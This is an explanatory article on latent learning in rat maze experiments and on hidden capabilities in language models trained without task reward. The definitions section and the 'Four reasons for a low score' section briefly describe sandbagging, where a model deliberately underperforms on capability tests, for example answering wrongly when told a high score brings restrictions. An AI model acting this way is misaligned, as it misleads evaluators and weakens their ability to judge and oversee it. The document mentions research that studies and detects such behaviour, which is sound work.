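# Latent learning in animals and hidden capabilities in AI models trained without task reward

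## Learning and performance: the distinction behind the question

Latent learning is learning that happens without a task reward and shows in behaviour only once a goal makes it useful. A task reward, such as food at the end of a maze or a point for a correct answer, is feedback that depends on success at the task later tested. Psychologists took the idea of latent learning from maze experiments on rats in 1929 and 1930 and argued over it for decades. The idea has since returned in neuroscience, and also in artificial intelligence research because developers train language models on large amounts of text before rewarding them for success at any task.

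A test records what a learner does, but the people who set it usually want to know what the learner can do. A driving examiner watches someone drive for half an hour, then licenses them to drive for years. A company about to release an AI model wants to know whether the model could help a stranger write malicious software, but it has only the answers the model gave under particular conditions. Test results can overstate or understate ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a student who passes by cheating, without having the knowledge, and another who has the knowledge but fails because of nerves.

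Psychologists of memory distinguish learning from performance. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as the relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer to new settings. Performance is what an observer can measure during or just after training, and it fluctuates. Their example of latent learning is a newcomer to a city who rides the bus to work every day. The passenger learns the route by watching, but nobody can tell until the passenger has to drive it.

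Linguists and philosophers make a similar distinction between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how close its behaviour comes to that standard in an actual test. This distinction overlaps with the one between learning and performance, but learning is a change, whereas competence is a state that an animal can have without learning, such as a spider's ability to build a web. In latent learning, the learner has acquired a competence but has not yet shown it in its behaviour.

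People who evaluate AI models often confuse performance with competence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) observes that evaluators often treat good benchmark results as sufficient for competence and bad results as a sign that it is missing. Millière and Rathkopf say instead that researchers do warn that a high score may overstate a model's competence but almost never consider that a low score may understate it, probably because they reasonably want to avoid attributing human abilities to machines too easily. The two accounts differ on how readily researchers trust high scores, but they agree that researchers read too much into low ones, which is the mistake that matters for latent learning.

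### The law of effect

Early theories of animal learning left little room for learning that stays hidden. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) proposed two laws and argued that they account for all learning, including imitation and reasoning. Under the law of effect, when an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, so the animal is more likely to repeat them when the situation recurs. Connections weaken when discomfort accompanies or closely follows the response. Under the law of exercise, a connection also strengthens with the number, vigor and duration of the animal's responses.

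To keep the law of effect from being empty, Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or preserve. An observer can therefore identify it without guessing at the animal's feelings. To show that timing also matters, he asks the reader to imagine four boxes from which a cat can escape to food by turning a button, with doors that open 1, 5, 50 and 500 seconds after the turn. The cat would form the habit fastest in the 1-second box and almost certainly never in the 500-second box, because the satisfaction arrives too late to attach to the right movement.

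Stimulus-response theory is the wider family of views that grew up around such laws. It holds that an animal learns by forming and strengthening bonds between stimuli and responses. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call it the bedrock of psychology in the first half of the twentieth century and mention a popular analogy for it, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. If learning is the strengthening of a connection between a situation and a response, then learning and behaviour change together. On this view, a researcher who counts a rat's wrong turns each day is more or less measuring what the rat has learned.

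No serious stimulus-response theorist thought that behaviour depends on learning alone. Thorndike listed hunger, fatigue and sleep, along with learning, among the things that make an animal respond differently to the same situation. Clark Hull, whose *Principles of Behavior* (1943) was the most complete version of the theory, built the point into his equations. According to *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021), Hull made the probability of a response depend on two quantities: habit strength (the power of a stimulus to set off the response) and drive, such as hunger. Suppose a hungry rat hears a tone, presses a lever and gets food. Eating reduces its hunger, which strengthens the bond between the tone and the lever-press. After a large meal, the same rat may press less, although its habit is as strong as before. B. F. Skinner had a comparable pair of terms, reflex reserve and reflex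 strength.

Both sides in the later debate accepted some distinction between learning and performance, but they disagreed about what an animal learns and what reward does.

### Why learning without reward was a challenge

Food at the end of a maze can improve a hungry rat's performance in two ways. It can produce learning, by strengthening the rat's tendency to make the turns that led to the food, and it can motivate the rat to go where the food is. In ordinary training it does both on every trial, so researchers cannot tell from a drop in errors how much of the improvement came from each.

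The theories make different predictions when the maze contains no food. If reward is what strengthens the correct turns, a rat that has wandered through a maze for a week without finding food should have learned little that would help it reach food later. Once food appears, it should improve at roughly the pace of a beginner. Edward Tolman, the Berkeley psychologist who led the opposition to this account, held that animals learn how the parts of their surroundings relate to one another and build what he later called a cognitive map. On his view, the rat has been learning all week, and the food only gives it a reason to use what it knows.

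The law of exercise complicates this contrast. Thorndike accepted that repetition alone can strengthen a response, so his system allowed for some learning without reward or punishment. But repetition strengthens whatever the animal does most, and a rat that enters dead ends about as often as it avoids them is practising both. If it took the correct turns more often, those turns should grow stronger and its errors should start to fall immediately, before it received any food. Neither this law nor the law of effect accounts for learning that leaves the error count unchanged for days and then appears when food arrives. The maze experiments of 1929 and 1930 tested for this pattern.

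Soderstrom and Bjork conclude that reinforcement (psychologists' term for reward as a means of teaching) is necessary to reveal learning but not to produce it. Both claims go further than the bus passenger example. Someone who has to drive to work has a reason to use the route, but calling that reason a reinforcement stretches the word. And an animal that gets no food may still get something else it wants, such as a way out of the maze, a point that stimulus-response theorists would emphasize.

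### The machine-learning vocabulary

The same questions arise for language models, in different words. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have more than a trillion parameters.

A *training objective* is the quantity that training pushes up or down by adjusting the parameters. For language models the usual one is the probability of the token that really comes next. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write it for a sequence of tokens $u_0, \dots, u_n$ as

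$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the parameters and $k$ for the number of earlier tokens the model can use. Training adjusts $\Theta$ to make the sum as large as possible. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 adds about −0.11 to the sum at that point, and a model that gives it 0.1 adds about −2.30.

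*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, often trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because each prediction can be checked against the actual next token. A model might be trained on thousands of pages of chemistry without ever being given a chemistry test. Unlike a wandering rat, it gets feedback at every token, but the feedback is about prediction, not the tasks that people will later set.

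Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues any text it is given. If the text is "How long should I boil an egg?", the model may well produce three more questions about eggs, since web pages often contain lists of questions.

*Post-training* is all the training that comes afterwards, by demonstrations or by reward, and it shapes how a model behaves on tasks. After post-training, the same model would answer the question about the egg. Van Duijn and colleagues consider it an open question whether this stage mostly adds knowledge or mostly makes knowledge from pretraining easier to use.

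*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. A company might fine-tune a model on a few thousand customer letters and the company's replies. Fine-tuning typically takes minutes to hours, while pretraining a large commercial model can take months.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by reward. Dolan and Dayan list the four parts of a typical problem, illustrated here with a maze: states (the junctions), actions (the turns available at each), transitions (where each turn leads) and utilities (what the food is worth to an animal given its current hunger). The learner has to find a policy, a choice of action for each state, that collects the most utility in the long run. A developer may have a language model write several solutions to a mathematics problem, use a checking program to give +1 to the correct ones and −1 to the others, and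 adjust the model's parameters so that solutions like the correct ones become more likely, much as Thorndike held that reward strengthens the responses that precede it.

*Prompting* is giving a model text, called a prompt, to respond to. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, but the wording of the prompt can change the response a lot. Including two worked examples before a question, for instance, often produces a better answer than the question alone.

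*Elicitation* is any method of getting a model to show an ability it already has, from better prompts to fine-tuning. A model may fail a word problem when told to give only a number but solve it when told to write out its steps first. A hidden capability is an ability that ordinary testing does not show.

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a capability test. For example, a model might solve a set of arithmetic problems in ordinary use but get them wrong when told in the prompt that a high score will lead to restrictions on it.

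In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose, as a rough definition, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents. They identify the model with its core function, which turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. The rest of the system counts as background conditions, including the hidden instructions that a company places before a user's message and the method of picking a token from the probabilities. They acknowledge that this division is partly a convention, but it is useful because any test score comes from a model together with a set of conditions, and the same model might have scored differently under other conditions.

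### Four reasons for a low score

Suppose a language model gets three out of twenty chemistry questions right. This score has at least four possible explanations, all of which also apply to rats and schoolchildren.

The model may lack the ability, perhaps because its training text contained little chemistry or because it retained little of it. In that case, rewording the questions will barely help, and the score will rise only if the model learns more chemistry.

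A learner may also have an ability but not show it because nothing has called for it. The bus passenger is in this position until the day of the drive. So is a base model that is given a chemistry question and continues with another, as an exam paper would. Millière and Rathkopf mention the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a mark on an animal and watches whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal might recognise itself but leave the mark alone because the mark doesn't bother it. Latent learning is a case of this kind in which the learner gained the ability without a task reward.

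The third explanation is that the learner misunderstood the test, or that the tester ran it badly. A test often requires some skill besides the one it is meant to measure. A psychologist can test whether babies know that a hidden object still exists by waiting for them to reach for it, but reaching is itself a skill, and *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) points out that it can mask knowledge a baby already has. Similarly, someone testing whether a language model is sensitive to grammar can ask it which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", but the model then has to make an explicit judgement about grammar as well as track it. The tester could instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Other tests leave too little room to work, such as mental arithmetic set for someone who needs pen and paper, or a prompt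 that requires an immediate answer to a six-step problem. Marking can also be at fault, as when a scoring program expects "4.0 g" and rejects "4 grams".

Finally, the learner may have withheld the ability. For example, a pupil who prefers the easier class has a reason to fail the placement test. In AI models, this is called sandbagging, and researchers now study it by building models that sandbag and trying to detect it.

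The borders between these four cases are not always sharp. A vague prompt can count as a failure to call for the ability or as a badly run test, and the choice matters little. Interference is harder to classify. Millière and Rathkopf describe a bilingual child who stumbles in a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way, and neural networks in which memorised answers interfere with a general method the network has also learned. In both examples the ability is present, the test requires it and nobody is withholding it, so interference fits none of the four cases cleanly.

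A tester can try to separate the explanations for a low score by changing one thing at a time, such as supplying a goal, rewriting the questions, or removing a reason to fail. Further training is the hardest change to interpret, because it can raise a score either by bringing out an existing ability or by teaching a new one. Clearer questions and more room to work help a learner that was attempting the task, but they may do nothing for one that was withholding its ability by deliberately giving wrong answers to questions it understood.

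## 1929 to 1948: rats that learned mazes before they were fed

When Tolman joined the psychology department at Berkeley in 1918, he had to suggest a new course. He proposed comparative psychology and soon acquired some rats. In an autobiographical sketch reprinted in Ritchie's memoir *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), he recalled that he had been clumsy in the laboratory as a student but could build mazes. Tolman accepted that motivation matters in learning, but he objected to Thorndike's law of effect because it had satisfaction arrive after the animal acted and then somehow work backwards on whichever nerve connections were active last. He thought that a rat in a maze must be learning a layout. He wrote that the original crucial experiments for this view were the ones on latent learning that H. C. Blodgett began.

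### Food on the seventh day

Blodgett published *The Effect of the Introduction of Reward upon the Maze Performance of Rats* in 1929. Hungry rats ran a six-unit alley maze once a day, and entering a blind alley counted as an error. One group found food in the box at the end from the first day. A second group found food there from day 3 on, and a third from day 7 on. Before then, the rats in these two groups ate only in their home cages, about two hours after each run. According to Thorndike, a meal that late could not have strengthened any turn in the maze.

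The errors of the rats that always found food fell in the usual way. The other rats barely improved while the box was empty. Croake (1973), in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a Spanish-language review of learning without reinforcement, reports that the unfed rats entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Once they found food, they almost immediately made as few errors as the rats that had always found it. The day-3 group's errors also dropped sharply after its first meal in the maze.

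On day 7 a rat reached the food only after finishing its run, so the food could not affect its errors until day 8. By then the rat had received one reward in the maze, as had a rat in the always-fed group before its day 2 run. If rats learned only from reward, the two should do about equally well on those runs. The late-fed rats improved far more than this would predict, and Blodgett called whatever they had learned in the first six days latent learning.

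Other experimenters did not always get this result. Croake lists six studies of this type with positive results, including Blodgett's own, and two failures, by Reynolds in 1945 and by Meehl and MacCorquodale in 1949. Blodgett used wet mash as the reward, while the two failed studies used dry food, which Croake thinks may explain the difference. Reynolds's rats had also been in mazes before. Both explanations are plausible, but Croake offers them after the results were known, and a proper test would change only the type of food.

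### Ten days with an empty box

In 1930 Tolman and C. H. Honzik published a larger version of the experiment. Tolman later said that Honzik did the work and that he himself got some of the credit. They used a maze of 14 T-shaped units and more rats per group than Blodgett, and they added a group that never found food. A second group always found food, and a third found an empty box for ten days and then food from day 11. All the rats were hungry. Graphs of the experiment often label the groups HR (hungry, rewarded), HNR (hungry, not rewarded) and HNR-R (hungry, not rewarded, then rewarded). Tufts University's teaching handout *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* uses these labels in its graph of running times over 22 days.

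Each rat ran once a day. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the late-fed rats performed as well as the rats that had eaten there every day, according to Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze*. Ormrod (2007), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, notes that the late-fed rats then did slightly better than the others. They improved much faster than beginners do.

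The never-fed rats had the same practice but showed no such drop in errors, so ten or eleven days of practice alone doesn't explain the sudden improvement.

Both unfed groups did improve somewhat while the box was empty, according to Ormrod. *Tell me why* (2024), a review of research on episodic memory, calls the never-fed group's improvement small and attributes it to the minor reward of getting out of the maze. So some of what these rats learned showed in their behaviour even without food, and only the rest was latent. Blodgett's rats are the clearer example of learning that leaves performance unchanged.

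Ormrod concludes that the late-fed rats must have learned just as much in the first ten days as the rats that were eating. Equal error counts cannot establish this, because the reward a rat has recently come to expect also affects how hard it tries. Ormrod also describes an experiment in which Elliott fed one group of rats bran mash, a favourite, and another group sunflower seeds, which rats like less. The mash group ran faster. After Elliott switched it to seeds on the tenth day, it became slower than the group that had eaten seeds from the start, though its rats had presumably not forgotten the maze. If a disappointing change of reward can push performance below that of a steadily rewarded group, a pleasant change might push it above. The late-fed rats' small lead on the always-fed group would then be weak evidence of how much each had learned.

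A more direct way to measure the value of unrewarded experience is to compare it with no experience of the maze. This requires a *naive control*, a learner that lacks the unrewarded experience but is otherwise treated the same. Croake describes a 1931 experiment by Haney that used this comparison. Haney let one group of rats explore a maze for a total of 72 hours over four nights, while the control rats spent those nights in a rectangular alley without dead ends. Both groups then ran the maze once a day for 18 days with food at the end. The rats that had explored the maze made half as many errors as the control rats at the start, and they kept an advantage throughout. Handling and time away from the home cage can't account for this, since the control rats had both.

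Latent learning doesn't seem to depend on a rat's freedom to move backward in the maze. Tolman fitted some of his mazes with doors, and an experimenter named Daub tested rats that could only move forward. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) reports that rats showed latent learning whether or not they could move backward, but notes that the form of the early exposure can greatly affect later learning.

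Textbooks have often made the Berkeley results sound more decisive than they were. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. Persistent errors included the claims that these experiments proved unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, and that behaviourist theories could not explain the results. Behaviourists did have explanations, most of which start from the possibility that the maze contained some reward even without food.

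### Food on the left, water on the right

Around 1940, Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran the experiment that Tolman considered probably the best demonstration of latent learning. It was done, "unfortunately" in Tolman's word, at the University of Iowa. Spence was not an ally of Tolman's. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) describes Spence's research programme at Iowa as like-minded with Hull's at Yale.

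The maze was a simple Y, with a box of food at the end of the left arm and a box of water at the end of the right. Before each day's runs, Spence and Lippitt gave the rats as much food and water as they wanted, so the animals were neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats still ran, because after every run the experimenters moved them from the end box to a living cage with other rats. Each rat made four runs a day for seven days, two to each side, for a total of 14 visits to each box.

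Then the experimenters made half the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite. Both differences were statistically significant.

This design addresses a weakness in the earlier ones. In the Berkeley mazes, the rat's run always ended in the same box, whether or not the box contained food. If leaving the maze is mildly rewarding, that reward could have strengthened the correct turns a little each day, and the food would then have made the rat perform a response it already had. In the Y-maze, rats returned to the living cage equally often after running to each side, so the return gave neither turn an advantage. A single strengthened response also could not have sent hungry rats left and thirsty rats right. The two groups had the same training and differed only in whether the experimenters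 later made them hungry or thirsty. The rats therefore seem to have learned something about where the food and water were.

The rats also had to choose before they got anything to eat or drink. Up to that point, the first run is equivalent to a *probe trial*, a test without reinforcement that measures what an animal already knows. On later runs, the rats would also have been learning from the reward.

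Some rats favoured one side during training, and Croake reports that Spence and Lippitt used this to make the test harder. They made the rats that favoured the food side thirsty and those that favoured the water side hungry, so a rat that kept to its usual side would have gone the wrong way.

Croake also reports a failure that Tolman leaves out of his summary. When the experimenters swapped the rats' needs the next day, the rats did not switch sides. A rat that knows where both food and water are should be able to use either fact as its needs change. Perhaps a day of rewarded runs to one side had already produced a habit, or the knowledge was too weak to outweigh a recent success. Meehl and MacCorquodale got a better result in 1948, with 40 training runs in a T-maze whose arms each had an extra turn. When they changed the rats' motivation, the rats made a significant number of appropriate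 choices. Croake suggests that the extra turns gave the rats more cues to tell the two sides apart. Kendler found no effect in a similar experiment in 1947, which used only 12 rats and dry biscuit as the food. The Y-maze result is good evidence for learning that can serve either of two goals, but rats did not show it reliably.

### The switchboard and the map

In 1948 Tolman published the theory that these experiments are now best known for. He wrote that everyone agreed on the facts of maze learning but disagreed about what went on inside the rat. He compared the stimulus-response view to a telephone switchboard, and made fun of the idea that reward strengthens its connections by imagining the satisfied part of the rat telephoning the operator to say that the last connection was good and she should hold it.

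Tolman compared the rat's brain to a map control room. In his account, the nervous system lets in only some stimuli and works them up into a tentative map of routes, paths and the relations between places. This map determines what the rat does.

Tolman's 1932 book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, gives a better idea of what such a map might consist of. He argued that when an animal learns, it comes to expect that a certain action, in response to a certain sign, will lead to a certain further thing. A rat might learn that a left turn at the white door leads to a narrow alley. In the autobiographical sketch that Ritchie reprints, Tolman emphasises that each expectation belongs to a larger field of expectations. On this account, a rat can form an expectation about the alley while it has no interest in reaching it, and use that expectation later if someone puts food there.

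Tolman distinguished between narrow *strip maps* and broad *comprehensive maps*. A strip map connects the animal's position to its goal by a single path. A comprehensive map covers a wider area, so the animal can still find its way if it starts somewhere else or the usual path is closed. Both kinds can be accurate, and a rat with either one takes the same route in the same time as long as conditions stay the same. Tolman held that the difference appears only when the experimenter changes something.

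Tolman acknowledged that the latent learning experiments cannot show how wide a rat's map is. Blodgett's rats found food at the end of an unchanged maze, so a narrow strip map would have been enough. To investigate width, Tolman relied on experiments that altered the surroundings. He mentions two of Lashley's rats that had learned a maze and then pushed up the cover near the start, climbed out and ran straight across the top to the food.

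*Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, published in 1946, describes the best-known of these experiments, the sunburst maze. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained 56 rats to cross a round table, enter an alley on the far side and follow a winding path to food. Then they blocked the alley and added a fan of straight paths leading from the table. The rats went a few inches into most of these paths before running all the way along one. Ormrod points out that if the rats had learned only a response to the original alley, they should have picked a path close to it. Few did, and the most popular choice was a path that ended about four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been.

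But according to *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis, a lamp behind the food was the only source of light in the room and the only explicit visual cue apart from the maze. Delmore argues that because the lamp stayed visible during the test, the rats could head for it without storing any information about distances or directions. The meta-analysis also finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of rats taking short cuts.

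Ritchie's follow-up gave a more modest result. He trained 50 rats to find food at one end or the other of a T, then rotated the table and starting path 180 degrees and offered them a fan of new paths. Of the 42 that chose a path within seven minutes, most ran towards the correct side of the room, but not towards the exact spot where the food had been. Tolman concluded that their maps were not entirely strip-like, but not fully adequate either. The evidence for comprehensive maps was thus weaker than the evidence that rats learn without food, so one could accept latent learning while doubting that rats work out new routes.

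Tolman listed four conditions that make maps narrow: brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too many repetitions of the original path, and too much motivation or frustration. He applied the last condition to people and blamed narrow maps for prejudice and even war.

### Whether Tolman meant a map in the head

Most psychologists and philosophers who cite the 1948 article think Tolman broke with behaviourism by proposing that rats carry an inner representation of their surroundings. Delmore argues instead that the "map" was a metaphor, and sometimes an actual diagram, that helped a psychologist predict behaviour from the conditions that influence it. In Delmore's view, Tolman was continuing an old quarrel among behaviourists about whether psychology should be more than the physiology of nerves and muscles.

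Much in Tolman's career supports this. He wrote the article as a lecture for a general audience, an odd occasion for announcing a theory of the mind, and he hardly mentioned maps again in the twelve years before his last publications. In 1959 he was still describing his theoretical terms as "merely an aid to thinking". A diagram that he labelled "cognitive map" in 1949 shows a person whose route to sexual activity is blocked by punishment and who turns to aggression against outsiders. The diagram has nothing to do with geography. Earlier readers also found the idea vague. O'Keefe and Nadel argued in their 1978 book that the brain really contains a map of space, and they distinguished their proposal from Tolman's, which they thought was more of a metaphor.

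Some of Tolman's own words are harder to fit with this account. In the 1948 article, he wrote that something like a field map "gets established in the rat's brain". Delmore treats the phrase as loose imagery, but it at least suggests something inside the animal. In his autobiographical sketch, first published in 1952, Tolman rejected the idea that a theory could consist purely of formulas linking conditions to behaviour. He thought that every theorist also assumes something about what the states in between are like, whether or not they say so. He called his own assumptions a "pseudo-brain model", and added that it was "far more 'pseudo' than it is 'brain'". He seems to have believed that something in the rat functioned as a map, but he didn't claim to know what it was.

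## The 1940s and 1950s: was the reward really absent?

Blodgett's late-fed rats found no food in the maze for six days, but other events may have rewarded them. An experimenter lifted each rat out at the end of its run, and about two hours later it ate in its home cage. Psychologists who believed that learning requires reinforcement pointed to events like these. Until the mid-1950s, they and Tolman's allies ran experiments to test whether small, unplanned rewards had taught the rats the maze.

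### Possible rewards in an empty maze

The most obvious candidate for a hidden reward is leaving the maze. If a rat dislikes the maze and the experimenter always lifts it out of the same box, reaching that box brings relief. Croake makes this criticism of a 1950 experiment by Spence, Bergmann and Lippitt that found latent learning.

The home cage could have acted as a reward through *secondary reinforcement*, in which a stimulus that regularly comes before food can become rewarding itself. Under Thorndike's law, a meal two hours later can't directly reinforce a correct turn, but a chain of stimuli could connect the two. The end box comes just before the experimenter's hand, the hand before the cage, and the cage before the food. An empty end box might then be a mild reward even for a rat that has never eaten in it.

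In 1940 C. E. Buxton tried to remove both of these rewards. He let rats spend three nights in a maze of 12 T-shaped units, but put them in and took them out at various points, so that no single box was linked to being picked up or returned to the cage. Then he placed each hungry rat in the goal box, let it eat a few bites and moved it to the entrance. The rats that had explored the maze were better at finding their way back to the food than rats that had not.

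Buxton's procedure did not address the blind alleys. A rat that enters one has to stop and turn round, and getting out may be rewarding. In 1951 Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota built a copy of Blodgett's maze and let rats explore it for two days without food or water. When they then put each rat at the entrance, it tended to avoid the blind alleys. MacCorquodale and Meehl could find no ordinary reward in the maze and concluded that the rats had learned because escaping the blind alleys was rewarding. Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, notes that rats can begin to avoid blind alleys after as little as fifteen minutes.

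This means some of the supposedly hidden learning was already visible. Even Blodgett's classic result may contain a trace of it. Croake's 1973 review reports that Blodgett's unfed rats had not improved by the seventh day, but Croake's earlier thesis, *The Effect of Unrewarded Exploration Upon Maze Learning in Rats* (1963), reports that they made "almost as many" errors as on the first. Reinforcement theorists needed only a small preference for the true path as a starting point for their explanation.

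This line of argument is risky because a determined theorist can always find a reward afterwards. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, observed that researchers can usually tell whether an event is satisfying only by seeing whether an animal learns from it, so citing the satisfaction as the cause of the learning is circular. Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, quotes a partial solution: food that reinforces one response will also reinforce others, in other situations and other animals. By that standard, someone who thinks the rats learned because they were removed from the maze should show that rats will also learn other responses, such as pressing a lever, in order to be removed.

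### From reward to incentive

In Hull's 1943 theory, reward strengthened a habit by reducing a drive, and the amount of reward helped determine how strong the habit could become. According to *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, a university course text, habit strength in Hull's formula rises towards a ceiling as trials accumulate. On this account, the late-fed rats should have improved gradually once they were fed, but their performance jumped after one meal.

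Croake credits the latent learning experiments with pushing Hull to add a separate quantity, *K*, for incentive motivation. In a simplified form, the later theory is

$$E = D \times K \times H$$

where $E$ is the strength of the tendency to respond, $D$ is drive, $K$ is incentive and $H$ is habit strength. The amount of reward now affected $K$ instead of $H$. A very small reward could therefore build a strong habit, which would stay mostly unused until a better reward raised $K$. If $D$ is 2 and $H$ is 0.5, raising $K$ from 0.1 to 1 raises $E$ from 0.1 to 1 with no new learning of the route.

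This brought Hull much closer to Tolman, since both now held that food at the end of the maze could lead a rat to use what it had learned earlier. They still disagreed about whether the earlier learning had needed any reward, and about whether the rat had learned responses or the layout of the maze.

Of the reinforcement accounts, Jensen considered MacCorquodale and Meehl's the most satisfactory. In their account, while the maze contains no food, the rat forms a slightly stronger habit of taking the true path than of entering the blind alleys. The difference barely shows because ordinary hunger is the only drive acting on it. Once the rat finds food, the sights and smells of the maze become connected with a drive for food. On the next run, they arouse this new drive in addition to the rat's hunger. The combined drive multiplies both habits, which widens the gap between them, and errors fall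 abruptly.

As an invented example of how this could work, suppose a maze has six choice points, and exploration has left a habit strength at each one of 0.55 for the true path and 0.45 for the blind alley. Hunger supplies a drive of 2, and one meal in the maze adds 8. Hull assumed that response tendencies fluctuate from moment to moment, so the gap between the two varies randomly around its average, with a standard deviation of 1. The rat takes whichever path has the stronger tendency at that moment.

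| Invented case | Total drive | True path | Blind alley | Average gap | Chance of true path | Errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explored, not yet fed in the maze | 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 58% | 2.5 |
| Explored, after one meal there | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 84% | 1.0 |
| New to the maze, after one meal there | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 50% | 3.0 |

After a single meal, the experienced rat's errors drop by more than half, and it doesn't need a map or any idea of where the food is for this to happen. The new rat doesn't benefit from the meal because it has no preference to multiply.

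But the result depends on generous assumptions. If the meal only doubled the total drive, errors would fall to about 2.1, too small a drop to count as a sudden improvement. The result also depends on the choice rule. Multiplying both tendencies by the same number leaves their ratio at 55 to 45, so if rats chose in proportion to that ratio, they would make 2.7 errors both before and after the meal.

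Donald Thistlethwaite, who sided with Tolman, objected that a freely exploring rat wanders in every direction, and he saw no reason why the true path should reward it more than any other alley. Jensen adds that in Hull's own theory repeated effort weakens a response, so using the true path often should, if anything, drive the rat into the blind alleys. The reward of escaping dead ends partly answers Thistlethwaite's objection, because a freely exploring rat runs into them too.

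### Four designs and an uneven record

In 1951 Thistlethwaite reviewed the field in an article with 76 references and sorted the experiments into four designs. Croake's 1973 review uses the same four designs and lists positive and negative studies for each, including some published after Thistlethwaite's article.

| Design | Before the test | At the test | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
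| Unrewarded runs | Rats make a series of runs through a maze with little or no reward | Food appears in the maze | 6 | 2 |
| Free exploration | Rats wander or live in the empty maze | Food appears in the maze | 9 | 2 |
| Satisfied needs | Rats with no hunger or thirst run a maze containing food or water | The rats are hungry or thirsty | 6 | 2 |
| Competing need | Thirsty rats run a maze containing food, or hungry rats one containing water | The rats have the other need | 6 | 11 |

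These counts are only a rough guide. Croake classifies a 1946 experiment by Karn and Porter as positive although its differences were not statistically significant. Studies by Gleitman and by Fehrer also found non-significant tendencies in the expected direction, but Croake classifies both as negative. A 1951 study by Walker appears in both the positive and negative groups.

Jensen thought free exploration was the easiest design to interpret because it allows a proper naive control, as in Haney's experiment. Blodgett's unfed rats, by contrast, differed from his always-fed rats in more than their knowledge of the maze. If explorers need less training than the control rats, the difference is called *savings*.

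J. P. Seward's 1949 experiments used this design with a T-maze. His rats explored for 30 minutes on each of three days. On the fourth day they spent three more minutes in the maze and about 25 minutes in a separate box. Seward then put each rat directly into one of the two end boxes, where it found food for the first time. After it had taken a few bites, he moved it to the start. Nearly all of the explorers ran to the correct side, while rats that had not explored did no better than chance. In another experiment, Seward gave each rat two minutes in both end boxes, only one of which contained food. The explorers still chose correctly, so they were not just returning to the last place they had been.

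Seward's result is hard to explain by a general food drive. If exploration leaves the tendencies to turn left and right about equally strong, multiplying both by the same drive favours neither. Hull and Spence could handle such cases by supposing that the sight of a particular box evokes faint eating responses, which then guide the animal towards it. This comes close to Tolman's idea that the rat expects food there.

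In 1949, Tolman and Gleitman gave rats equal experience of food in both end boxes of a T-maze, with nine visits to each. They then moved the boxes to another room, where they fed each rat in one and gave it an electric shock in the other. Two hours later, with the boxes back in place, 22 of 25 rats turned away from the side with the shock box. The earlier food can't explain this choice, since it had rewarded both turns equally. The rats must have learned which turn led to which box, but they were being rewarded with food while they learned it.

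The competing-need experiments went worst for Tolman. Kendler, who had already failed to find latent learning in 1947, ran another test with Mencher in 1948. Thirsty rats found water at both ends of a T-maze and food at only one. When the experimenters later made them hungry, the rats did not favour the side with the food. Both sides had water, so a habit of going to one side doesn't explain this failure well. Croake suggests that a strong need distracts a rat from taking in objects unrelated to that need, which fits Tolman's view that too much motivation narrows a rat's cognitive map.

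In other cases, habit seems to have hidden what the rats knew. Walker trained thirsty rats for ten days in a diamond-shaped maze with water on one side and food on the other, until 95% of them chose the water. He then removed the water for a week while the rats were still thirsty, and they gradually came to choose both sides equally often. When he made them hungry, they chose the food side significantly more often than chance. If Walker had tested them right after training, he might have reported that they had learned nothing about the food.

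Thistlethwaite concluded that latent learning is easiest to find when the maze is complex, or otherwise gives reliable measurements, when the rats strongly want the reward, and when the response used to show the learning did not bring a relevant reward during training. The results of *Eight drive-reward combinations*, a later runway experiment, are consistent with the point about complexity. Running without reward, or without hunger, mostly made no difference to how the rats performed afterwards. A runway has no layout to learn, so exploring it could hardly have helped them much. The researchers drew a conclusion closer to Hull's, that eating is the event that matters for this kind of learning.

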